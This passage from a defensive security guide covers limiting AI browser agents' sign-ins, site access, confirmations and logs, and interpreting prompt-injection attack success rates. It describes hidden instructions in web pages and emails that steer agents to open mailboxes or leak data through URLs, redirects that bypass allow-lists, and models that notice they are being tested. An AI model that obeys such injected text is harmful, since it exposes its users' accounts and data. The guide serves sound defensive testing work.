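Several products let the agent sign in without seeing the password. Google Password Manager can do this for Gemini. 1Password can do it for Claude but requires its own browser extension, which would be a reasonable exception to the third step. ChatGPT's cloud browser shows the user a secure form that sends the password straight to the remote browser, after a second model has checked the request for signs of phishing. These features protect the password but not the signed-in account, so the user should still approve sign-ins only for the accounts the task needs.

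### Limit where the agent may read and where it may act

Limiting which sites an agent may read keeps private data and hostile text on other sites away from the model. Limiting where the agent may act, by clicking or typing, prevents unwanted changes and closes many routes for sending data out. An agent shopping for a camera might need to read six review sites but act on only one shop's site.

An agent can leak stolen text just by opening a page, because the page's address can contain that text. A list of allowed sites can't filter by author, so allowing a forum lets the agent read any stranger's post there.

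#### Chrome's origin sets and checking model

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design that keeps separate lists for reading and acting:

1. The main model, called the planner, proposes a site that it needs for the task.
2. A separate gating function, which never sees web content, decides whether the site is relevant.
3. If so, Chrome adds the site's origin either to a read-only set or to a set where the agent may also click and type.
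4. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, including frames from unlisted origins inside a permitted page.

In this design, data from the readable sites can go only to sites where the agent may act. Chrome also allows the model to write only known, public addresses, so it can't hide private data in an invented one.

The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act. That may be why Gemini in Chrome could read a frame from another site, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner found a few weeks later. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) presents the limit to relevant sites as part of Chrome's current architecture but does not mention a separate read-only set. Anyone who relies on a read-only set should test for it with a page that contains a harmless frame from another site.

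A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action before Chrome performs it and rejects any that don't serve the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly, but it also has less context. If a hostile page leads the planner to choose the wrong hotel, the proposed action is still a hotel booking, and the critic may be unable to detect the error.

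#### Anthropic's site permissions

In Claude in Chrome's Manual mode, Claude first presents a plan listing the sites it wants to use, and it must ask before using any others. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says in one place that Claude asks before every action in this mode, and in another that Claude acts independently once the user has approved the plan. The second description seems closer to how the mode works, so the user should read the list of sites carefully. On sites where Claude needs permission for each action, the user can allow one action or choose "Always allow actions on this site". Allowing one action at a time is safer, but the user can later withdraw permission given with the "Always allow" option.

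In Auto mode, a safety check replaces most of these questions. Unlike Google's critic, the check receives the latest screenshot. This should help it catch mistakes that depend on what the page shows, but it also exposes the check to anything an attacker has written there. Auto is the default in the newer version of the side panel, so users who want to approve a plan have to switch to Manual.

Anthropic also blocks some categories of site outright, but it has shortened the list. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* listed banking, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges as blocked. The current examples are adult content and pirated content, and Claude asks for permission before it opens a financial site. An organisation that relied on the old block should add its banks' sites to its own blocklist.

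#### OpenAI's site approvals

ChatGPT's cloud browser needs the user's approval before it opens a new website. The user can instead let a model review the address and request approval only when it seems unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI does not recommend. Rules for individual sites override the general setting. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes similar approvals for the user's own Chrome, which last either for the current chat or permanently. The shorter approval suits most tasks, because a permanent one still applies after the user has forgotten about it.

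#### Playwright's origin lists

Playwright's tool server has `--allowed-origins` and `--blocked-origins`, and checks the blocked list first. This configuration is for an agent that compares fares on two sites:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "browser": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": [
        "@playwright/mcp@X.Y.Z",
        "--isolated",
        "--allowed-origins=https://www.airline.example;https://fares.example",
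        "--proxy-server=http://127.0.0.1:3128"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

`X.Y.Z` stands for a version that somebody has reviewed. The lists don't distinguish reading from acting, and Playwright says they are "not a security boundary". They don't affect redirects, so a permitted site can send the browser to one that isn't on the list, and someone can deliberately bypass them in other ways. They are good for catching an agent that goes to the wrong site by accident.

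The last line of the configuration sends the browser's traffic through a proxy. If the proxy has its own list of permitted domains, it can block a redirect that Playwright's list misses. An earlier Playwright page, *Networking and Security*, warned users never to open untrusted web content with the tool server, because a page could escape the browser and run code on the machine. An agent that has to visit unfamiliar sites should therefore run Playwright in a container or virtual machine.

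### Require confirmation for actions that are hard to undo

Purchases, messages, sharing, downloads and account changes all deserve a confirmation. Most other clicks don't, since people stop reading prompts that appear too often. The three main vendors cover these actions unevenly:

| Action | Claude in Chrome | Gemini in Chrome | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Prohibited | The user completes the payment | Asks first |
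| Messages | No specific rule | Asks first | Asks if the message makes a commitment |
| Sharing | Asks before changing permissions or authorizing access | Asks before changing the user's data | Asks before sharing personal information |
| Downloads | Asks first, and refuses files from untrusted sources | No specific rule | May ask before saving a file |
| Account changes | Cannot create accounts | The user creates accounts and accepts terms | Asks first |

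Anthropic's permissions guide prohibits purchases in every mode, but the company's Chrome Web Store listing for the extension, *Claude*, stated in June 2026 that Claude would ask before making one. Users are safest making purchases themselves and keeping saved cards where the agent cannot access them.

The most obvious gap in Claude's rules concerns sending messages. Anthropic suggests Manual mode for messages sent in the user's name, but does not list sending them among the actions that always need permission. A user who wants to approve each message could ask Claude to write only drafts. Claude might not follow that instruction, so a mail account that can't send would be safer.

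Google describes its confirmations more confidently in some places than in others. Berschadski writes that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action, but Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause". Google's help page says Gemini "aims to" ask, and lists buying something without permission among its possible mistakes. The cautious wording is probably accurate, because software often has to judge from the page whether a button places an order.

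OpenAI applies the same confirmations to site tools, which are actions that a web page offers directly to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, these tools may do things the visible page can't. Users have more reason to read the confirmation when they can't see what a tool will do.

The model may write the confirmation text after reading a hostile page, so the user should check the recipient, the amount and the account on the page itself before approving.

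### Keep files and internal addresses out of reach

OpenAI's Chrome extension can upload the user's files only if the user turns on "Allow access to file URLs" in Chrome's extension settings. Most people should leave that setting off, because a browser agent rarely needs their files. The extension also asks for permission each time before reading the browser history, with no option to allow this permanently. This is sensible because the history can include internal addresses and search terms from all the user's signed-in devices.

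Playwright's tool server blocks `file://` addresses by default and restricts uploads to the workspace folder. NewReleases' *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.55* records this change. The workspace may contain keys or private documents, so the server should start in an empty folder. Playwright describes these file restrictions, too, as a convenience rather than a security boundary. A container without access to important files protects them much better.

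A remote browser such as ChatGPT's is the most reliable way to protect a home or office network. If the browser runs on the user's own machine, an allow-list of sites will block internal addresses if it also covers redirects. Chrome's rule that the model may write only known, public addresses should also help, but a page can still try to send the browser to an internal address, and the checking model then decides whether to allow it.

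With Playwright, the proxy has to refuse internal destinations. Playwright's sample proxy command exempts `localhost` and a company's internal domain from the proxy. That makes sense for a developer testing a local website, but here it would let the agent reach the addresses the proxy is supposed to block. After setting up the proxy, the user can test it by asking the agent to open a harmless page on the local network and checking that the request fails.

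These limits will stop some tasks. For example, the user may have to attach the receipt to an expense claim by hand. If the agent needs the company wiki, the administrator can allow that one address and leave the rest of the network blocked.

### Keep logs and know how to revoke access

While the Gemini agent runs, Chrome shows each step in a work log. In the browsing history, an icon marks the sites the agent visited. The history is useful for checking the log, but it doesn't show what the agent typed into the pages.

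OpenAI records actions in a user's Chrome only as part of the conversation, for example in screenshots and tool calls. It keeps no separate complete record, so deleting the chat could destroy the best evidence of what happened. Playwright can save a record of a session with `--save-session`, which is off by default. These records may contain private data, so they need the same protection as the pages they came from.

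Before starting a task, the user should find out how to stop it. In Chrome, the user can click Stop or close the task's tab. ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps working after the user closes their laptop, so the user has to stop the task in ChatGPT.

If the agent may have followed an attacker's instructions, the user should work through these steps, preferably from another device:

1. Stop the task.
2. Sign out every session in the affected account's security settings. Clearing the agent's cookies removes only its own copy.
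3. Look for access that outlasts a session, such as shared files, connected apps, mail-forwarding rules and new recovery addresses.
4. Change the password if the agent could have seen or reset it.
5. Remove the agent's permissions and saved sign-ins.

The last step is in a different place for each agent. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* gives the locations for the desktop app, and the other settings are in the vendors' guides already described:

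| Agent | Where to remove its access |
|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Extension settings, under Permissions |
| ChatGPT in the user's Chrome | Desktop app, under Settings > Computer use > Manage |
| ChatGPT's built-in browser | Desktop app, under Settings > Browser |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Settings > Cloud browser, which also has the cookies |
| Gemini in Chrome | Google Password Manager settings, under "Gemini can sign in for you" |

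### Which limits rely on a model

Ordinary code applies the same rule every time, while a model has to judge each case and may judge wrongly. Vendors often describe both kinds of limit in the same confident language. This is how the main ones divide, as far as the documentation indicates:

| Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| Separate cookies in a profile or cloud browser | Code |
| Administrators' lists of permitted sites | Code |
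| Chrome's confirmation before listed banking and medical sites | Code |
| Chrome's restriction on addresses the model writes | Code |
| Playwright's origin lists | Code, but redirects get past it |
| Chrome's limit to sites relevant to the task | A model judges relevance, and the browser enforces the result |
| Chrome's critic and Claude's Auto mode | A model |
| Pauses before purchases and messages | Largely a model |
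| Claude's ban on following instructions in web pages and emails | A model |

Anthropic lists that ban among Claude's prohibited actions, alongside purchases and permanent deletions. It is effectively a rule against obeying injected prompts, and ordinary code cannot enforce it.

An administrator can test what a coded rule does, and the result will usually be the same each time. Coded rules aren't always stronger than model-based checks, though, as Playwright's lists show. Model-based checks are most useful for cases nobody could list in advance, such as a strange request on a permitted site.

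### Booking a trip

Suppose a user wants an agent to find a flight to Lisbon, book it through their airline account and handle the confirmation email. If the agent runs in the user's everyday browser, where they are already signed in to the airline, their email and everything else, it could finish nearly the whole task alone. But malicious instructions in a review on a travel site could also make it open the user's mailbox.

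Splitting the task in two is safer. The agent first compares fares in a signed-out browser with no connected apps. It can visit any travel site because it has no account to misuse. The user then picks a flight from its list.

For the booking, the user opens a separate profile, signs in to the airline, and sets these limits:

- **Sites:** The agent may read and act on the airline's own site and nowhere else.
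- **Payment:** The user removes any saved card from the airline account. The agent then can't pay even if a confirmation fails to appear, although it might still be able to spend loyalty points.
- **Confirmation:** The agent must stop before the final booking page. The user checks the dates, names, baggage and price there, and does not rely on the agent's summary.
- **Files and network:** The agent gets no access to the passport scan on the user's disk or to local addresses.
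- **Mail:** The mailbox stays signed in only in the everyday profile.

These limits will interrupt the task several times:

| Where the agent stops | What the user does |
|---|---|
| The airline emails a sign-in code | Reads the code in the everyday profile and types it in |
| Seat selection opens on a partner's site | Checks the address, then allows it for this task or chooses the seat by hand |
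| The form asks for a passport number | Types it in |
| The payment page appears | Enters the card details and completes the bank's check |
| The confirmation email arrives | Reads it, adds the flight to the calendar and gives the agent the dates if it is also booking a hotel |
| The airline blocks automated browsers | Books the flight in an ordinary browser |

The user does perhaps five minutes of work that the agent might have done, but an injection on the airline's site could then misuse only the airline account, for example to change a booking or copy the traveller's details. That would still be a nuisance, though the user's other accounts would not be exposed.

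How much the agent does at the payment page depends on the product. Claude can't make the purchase under Anthropic's current guide, and Gemini may ask the user to take over. ChatGPT's cloud browser asks for confirmation in the chat and may then complete the booking itself, if the site and the payment method allow it.

Someone who books trips every week may want the agent to handle the confirmation emails as well. They can create a mailbox used only for travel, forward booking confirmations to it automatically, and sign the agent in to that mailbox instead of their main one. A stranger who learns the address can still send it a hostile message, but the only other emails the agent can read there are itineraries. The forwarding rule should leave out the airline's password resets and sign-in codes.

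### What administrators can ban or restrict

In December 2025, the research company Gartner advised security chiefs to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future (Alger, 2025, *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?*). A ban still makes sense for people who work with payroll, patient records or cloud administration. For other staff, a short list of permitted sites would remove most of the risk and give them less reason to install an agent the company doesn't know about.

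#### Anthropic

Claude in Chrome is on by default for Team plans and most Enterprise plans, so an organisation may already have it without having decided to. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* describes a switch for the whole organisation, a permission for each custom role on Enterprise plans, and lists of permitted and blocked sites. The desktop app also has a built-in browser, part of Claude Cowork, which follows the same site lists but has a separate switch. An administrator who wants to ban both browser tools has to turn off both switches.

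Organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, get stricter defaults. The extension is off, and even after an owner turns it on, Claude can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default. Other organisations could start from a similar position, and Anthropic recommends beginning with a restrictive allowlist and a small pilot group.

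Anthropic also strongly advises against using the extension with work accounts that hold sensitive company data. Following this advice would rule out many of the tasks a company might buy the extension for, so before the pilot begins, the administrator needs to decide which accounts count as sensitive.

Administrators can set the Chrome policy `forceLoginOrgUUID` to limit which organisation's Claude accounts work with the extension. Without it, an employee might be able to sign in with a personal account that the company's site lists don't cover.

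#### OpenAI

OpenAI has separate switches for the built-in browser, the agent's use of that browser, the agent's use of Chrome through the extension, and Computer Use, which operates desktop applications. An administrator can permit only approved sites by setting the default to Block and adding an Allow rule for each origin. If several rules match, Block takes precedence. The rules can also forbid uploads or downloads on a particular site, and a user's approval can't override them.

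For the airline in the example, the rules might look like this:

| Site | Access | Uploads | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Block | Block | Block |
| `https://www.airline.example` | Allow | Block | Allow |

The download permission lets the agent fetch an itinerary. The administrator can also make each approval expire after one turn (the agent's work on a single message) and stop users from saving permanent approvals.

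An administrator can accidentally undermine these rules in two ways. OpenAI processes policies from top to bottom, and a policy marked "Stops after match" makes it skip every policy below, including the workspace-wide restrictions. A policy written to give one team an extra feature could therefore remove that team's site limits. Computer Use also has its own list of applications, separate from the site rules. If Computer Use stays on, the administrator should block web browsers in that list, or at least test whether the agent can open a forbidden site through one.

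#### Google

Google's administrator page *Gemini in Chrome* lists three policies for the agent. `GeminiActOnWebSettings` controls whether it may act on websites, while `GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs` and `GeminiActOnWebBlockedForURLs` control which URLs it may act on. Changes can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone, which is slow if the administrator is responding to an attack.

According to that page in May 2026, managed users could not yet use the agent, but Google said in another announcement that it was available to eligible Workspace users in the United States. Berschadski's August post also describes employees using it. Administrators should set the policies whether or not their users have the agent yet, so that it is already restricted when it becomes available.

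Companies that pay for Chrome Enterprise Premium can apply their data-loss rules to agents as well as people. According to Berschadski, Chrome inspects data as the agent moves it, and an agent can access only what its user can. But an employee may be allowed to use both a customer database and a public forum, so the company still needs a rule about what data may pass between them.

An administrator who restricts Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini also has to use device management to block unapproved browsers and extensions. Otherwise, an employee can install Comet and sign in to the same accounts.

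## Testing a browser agent's resistance to attack

A limit that relies on a model needs to be tested many times, unlike one enforced by code, because the model may ignore a hostile instruction nine times and follow it the tenth. Developers report the share of attacks that succeed as an attack success rate, usually in a system card, a document they publish with each new model.

An attack success rate means little without the details of the test behind it. Four sources each include cases where the same model has two very different rates: Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, VentureBeat's report on Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

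| Model and task | What differed | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, operating a desktop | 1 attempt or 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | Older or stronger attacker | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Opus 4.8, browsing | Safeguards on or off | 0.5% | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8, browsing with safeguards off | Counting attempts or scenarios | 31.5% | 62.8% |
| Opus 5, mixed tasks | Earlier or enlarged set of attacks | 2.0% | 4.8% |

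### What a rate depends on

A scenario is a task plus a place where the attacker has hidden an instruction, such as a request to summarise an inbox that contains one hostile email. A model's resistance to attack depends heavily on the kind of task. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test, even over 200 attempts, but a good coding result is no reason to trust a model with a browser.

The number of scenarios also matters. Anthropic's test of desktop use has only 14, so each one moves the result by about seven percentage points. With 200 attempts at each scenario, attackers beat Opus 4.8 at least once in 50% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with safeguards. The increase came from one scenario, where the attacker succeeded once in 200 attempts with safeguards and never without them, and not from the safeguards making the model worse.

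The attacker's budget is the number of attempts allowed in each scenario. An adaptive attacker uses earlier attempts to improve later ones, whereas a static test replays a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic warns that static tests can give a false sense of security, since a model may resist familiar attacks but fail to resist a new one.

Opus 5's results on the coding test depended heavily on the attacker's skill. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, trained a stronger version of its automated attacker and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. Opus 5 had a lower attack success rate than Fable 5.1 with the older attacker (2.68% versus 9.26%), but a higher one with the new attacker (90.93% versus 56.87%). Anthropic treats the new test as a stress test because the attacker had been trained on the same scenarios.

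Safeguards outside the model, such as a detector that scans web pages, can change the result just as much. A company that builds its own browser agent on the same model may not get the safeguards in Anthropic's products, so it should plan around the higher figure.

Testers can measure an attacker's success rate per attempt or per scenario, counting a scenario as a success if at least one attempt in it works. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios and succeeds 20 times. The rate per attempt is 2%. The rate per scenario could be anywhere from 2%, if all the successes came from two scenarios, to 20%, if each came from a different one. The rate per scenario is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

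Some tests also leave out attacks that the model never encountered, because a model that fails to navigate to the hostile page would otherwise look resistant.

Two figures for resistance to attack are comparable only if the same people ran the same test in the same way. Even a single developer's figures may not be comparable from one year to the next.

### Anthropic's browser results

Anthropic has published browser figures since it first previewed its Chrome extension. All the rates here are per attempt, except that the August 2025 figures are a share of test cases:

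| Test | Model or product | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 test cases, August 2025 | Claude for Chrome preview | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each, September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

There has been a lot of progress, but the tests changed each time, so the figures in the right-hand column aren't directly comparable. In August 2025, the original safeguards roughly halved the attack success rate. The second test used an adaptive attacker, against which the same safeguards only reduced the rate from 8.0% to 7.6% for Opus 4.5, according to Anthropic. The 1.4% figure came from improved safeguards.

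By Opus 4.8, attacks in the existing browser test almost never worked, so Anthropic hired professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) to find new attacks. The jump to 31.5% reflects this harder test, since the older Opus 4.7 scored 40.0% on it.

Anthropic's card confirms the 0.5% figure for Opus 4.8 with safeguards. This is the share of attempts that succeeded when thinking, an option that lets the model reason before it acts, was on. At least one attempt succeeded in 3.9% of the scenarios with thinking on, and no attempt succeeded with it off. The red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, so the test may have missed weaknesses that only Opus 4.8 has.

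Choosing a different model can undo much of this protection. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with safeguards and thinking on, followed the attacker's instructions in 23.6% of attempts on the same test. An organisation that lets staff choose a browser agent's model should look up this figure for each available model.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested a whole product, Claude Cowork, with the same kind of reused attacks. None succeeded in Auto mode. With the safeguards against prompt injection off, 29 attempts succeeded, eight of them against Fable 5.1 itself. In the other 21, a separate safety filter had passed the request to an older model, usually Opus 4.8, which then followed the attacker's instructions. So a user who chooses a resistant model may sometimes get answers from a different model. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and rated them all low in severity.

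Headline results on resistance to attack can mislead, as they did with Opus 5. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against the model in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. On the September set of 110 scenarios, attacks succeeded in 2.09% of attempts without safeguards, though still in none with Auto mode.

Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test included. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that the user pastes in. This complicates the advice to paste text into a chat instead of giving an agent access to an account. Pasting is still safer if the chat has no tools or connected apps, because the model then has little to misuse.

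### OpenAI's results and a shared benchmark

OpenAI reports the share of attacks its models resist rather than the share that succeed. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks (those hidden in outside content), up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The section on prompt injection gives no separate figure for browsing.

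The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI built partly because its latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used tests (*GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI also trains its models against this kind of attacker, which is a good way to improve them but may make them look more resistant than they are in a test that uses similar attacks.

The cheaper models resisted a smaller share of attacks than Astra. 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of attacks and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%. Attacks on Luna succeeded about 20 times as often as attacks on Astra. When GPT-6 launched in ChatGPT in October, Sol was the model for most paid plans and Luna was the model for free users.

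The nearest thing to an independent comparison is Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, which the company created with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. It takes attacks that worked in public competitions and replays them in 37 scenarios. The rates below are the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts:

| Model | Rate over 15 attempts |
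|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

These figures come from two system cards and are not quite comparable. Anthropic reports 1,804 attacks and OpenAI 1,810. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their safeguards against prompt injection, but tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on. Anthropic's comparison leaves out models that competitors had attacked directly, which tend to do worse because the attacks were tailored to them. Such differences probably can't explain the gap between 1.0% and 27.0%, but the gap between 8.5% and 9.2% means very little.

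The benchmark covers coding, tool use and operating a desktop, but has no category for browser agents. Desktop use is the closest category, and Fable 5.1 did worst there, at 4.1% over 15 attempts. That figure is more relevant than the average to anyone choosing a browser agent.

OpenAI tests browsing in another way, by giving its models office tasks in email, web and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counting harmful outcomes such as unauthorised payments. GPT-6 Astra caused a harmful outcome in 3.4% of cases. Adding a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation lowered that rate only slightly, to 3.0%, but the same policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0%. These results are useful evidence about an agent's own mistakes, but they don't measure how often injection attacks succeed.

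These figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. The relevant figures are in the card for the model the agent currently runs.

### Whether any remaining rate is acceptable

Anthropic announced that its safeguards had reduced the attack success rate to 11.2%, which Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called "still a catastrophic failure rate". He found it hard to imagine how releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He also doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the risk, though the extension relied on them to approve sites and risky actions.

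The rates have fallen a lot since then, but his argument doesn't depend on the exact number. An attacker can send the same message to many people at almost no cost, so even a low success rate produces victims. Anthropic largely accepts this. When it announced the adaptive test of Opus 4.5, it wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune.

The usual reply is that the model is only one layer of protection. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how providers combine measures that prevent attacks, detect them and limit the damage. In Auto mode, for example, one safeguard checks what the agent reads and another checks what it tries to do, so an attack has to get past both.

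There is a good argument for using several safeguards, but an extra one does not always add protection. Scanning incoming content cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 in coding from 56.87% to 12.80%. In desktop use, the rate was 0.07% with or without scanning.

Limiting what the agent can reach answers Willison better, because the limits still work after the model has failed to resist an attack. His objection seems right for an agent signed in to someone's main mailbox, even at a 0.5% attack success rate, since the user could lose several accounts to one successful attack. It is much weaker for a signed-out agent comparing fares.

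### The effect of repeated attacks

A small success rate adds up over many attacks. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

| Success rate per attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
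|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

Reducing the attack success rate to a tenth lets an agent face about ten times as many attacks for the same overall risk. An attacker who can automate the attacks can cancel that gain by making more attempts.

These numbers measure how often attacks succeeded in a test, not the probability of a breach in real use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's rates.

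Most pages contain no attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one page in 10,000 contains instructions aimed at agents, and that an employee's agent opens 100 pages on each of 250 working days. It would meet two or three attacks a year. If each attack had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 1.2%. But in a company with 500 such employees, the agents would meet about 1,250 attacks a year, and at least one success would be almost certain. The security team may therefore find the risk unacceptable even if it seems reasonable to each employee.

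Attack attempts are not independent. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt had had that same independent chance, ten attempts would have succeeded at least once in about 98% of the scenarios. The actual figure was 62.8%, so some attacks must have worked repeatedly while others never worked.

The simple calculation therefore overstates the chance that an attack will eventually succeed against someone who repeatedly faces the same few attacks. It also understates how far one effective attack can spread. In Anthropic's example, an email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. A company whose staff all use the same model and settings might see no successful attacks for months and then dozens in a morning.

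Anthropic argues that real attackers, unlike testers, usually don't know how the target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument holds for a custom agent inside a company, but it is weaker for a popular browser extension, which an attacker can install and practise on privately.

### A small test of one's own setup

A small test can show how an agent behaves with an organisation's own sites, accounts and settings, which published attack success rates cannot. The tester plants a harmless instruction where a stranger could write one, then checks whether the agent follows it.

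1. **Prepare test accounts.** Use invented data and pages that the organisation controls, and keep real customer records and real mailboxes out of the test.
2. **Choose ordinary tasks.** Five is enough to start with, such as summarising an inbox, sorting support tickets or comparing suppliers.
3. **Plant the instructions.** Each one should ask for something harmless that the user didn't request, such as opening a particular page on the organisation's own test server. Vary the wording and the location, for example an email, a comment, a page and an attached document.
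4. **Use the settings that staff use.** This includes the same model, permission mode, extensions and site lists. The site list has to permit the test page, or the tester won't know whether the model refused or the list blocked it.
5. **Check the server's log.** It shows whether the agent opened the page. The agent's own summary may leave that out.
6. **Confirm that the agent read the planted text.** Leave out any trial in which it never reached the text.
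7. **Run each task without the planted text too.** This shows whether the agent can do the job, and whether it sometimes opens the test page for other reasons.

The tester should record separately any trial in which the agent asked for approval. The safeguard worked in that trial, but a hurried employee might have said yes.

Limits enforced in code need a different test. The tester can act as the user and ask the agent to do something the rules forbid, such as opening a blocked site or uploading a dummy file. The model should comply with its user's request, leaving only the rule to block the action. This test doesn't work for a safeguard that compares the agent's actions with the user's request, because the user asked for the forbidden action.

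Testing with harmless instructions has drawbacks. A model may follow an instruction to open a test page because the action is harmless, even though it would refuse to forward private mail. It may also recognise that it is being tested. According to 鲍, OpenAI has noted that its models increasingly recognise test situations and sometimes mistake a test's obstacles for prompt injections. An administrator who writes 60 instructions in an afternoon is also unlikely to match a professional red-teamer.

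### How many trials a zero result needs

If no planted instruction works, the true success rate could still be well above zero. An agent that fails 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of passing 20 trials in a row. To rule out a given rate with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials that an agent with that rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time:

| Trials with no success | Highest rate still plausible |
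|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 598 | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If every attack fails, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the success rate. Few organisations will run the 600 trials needed to check a vendor's 0.5% figure. About 60 is a realistic target, which testers can reach by combining five tasks, four locations and three wordings. If all 60 attacks fail, the agent probably follows fewer than 5% of instructions like these, but the test gives little information about cleverer ones.

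The trials should differ as much as possible. Running six planted instructions ten times each also produces 60 results, but if each attack tends to work every time or never, the tester has learned about only six attacks. Similarly, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks against Fable 5.1 in Auto mode, which rules out a success rate above roughly 0.3% if the 1,100 attempts were independent. If attempts within each of the 110 scenarios tend to have the same outcome, the result only rules out success in more than about 2.7% of similar scenarios.

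Small differences between agents or settings are even harder to measure. In Anthropic's desktop test, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5, a difference Anthropic considers indistinguishable from noise. A tester who sees one successful attack with one setting and three with another, out of 60 trials each, has no good reason to prefer the first setting.

A single successful injection is much more informative than many failed ones, because it proves that a stranger's text can direct this agent in this setup. The tester should then work out what a hostile version of the same instruction could have reached, and remove that account, site or permission before rerunning the trial. The whole test is worth repeating whenever the vendor changes the model or the default permission mode.
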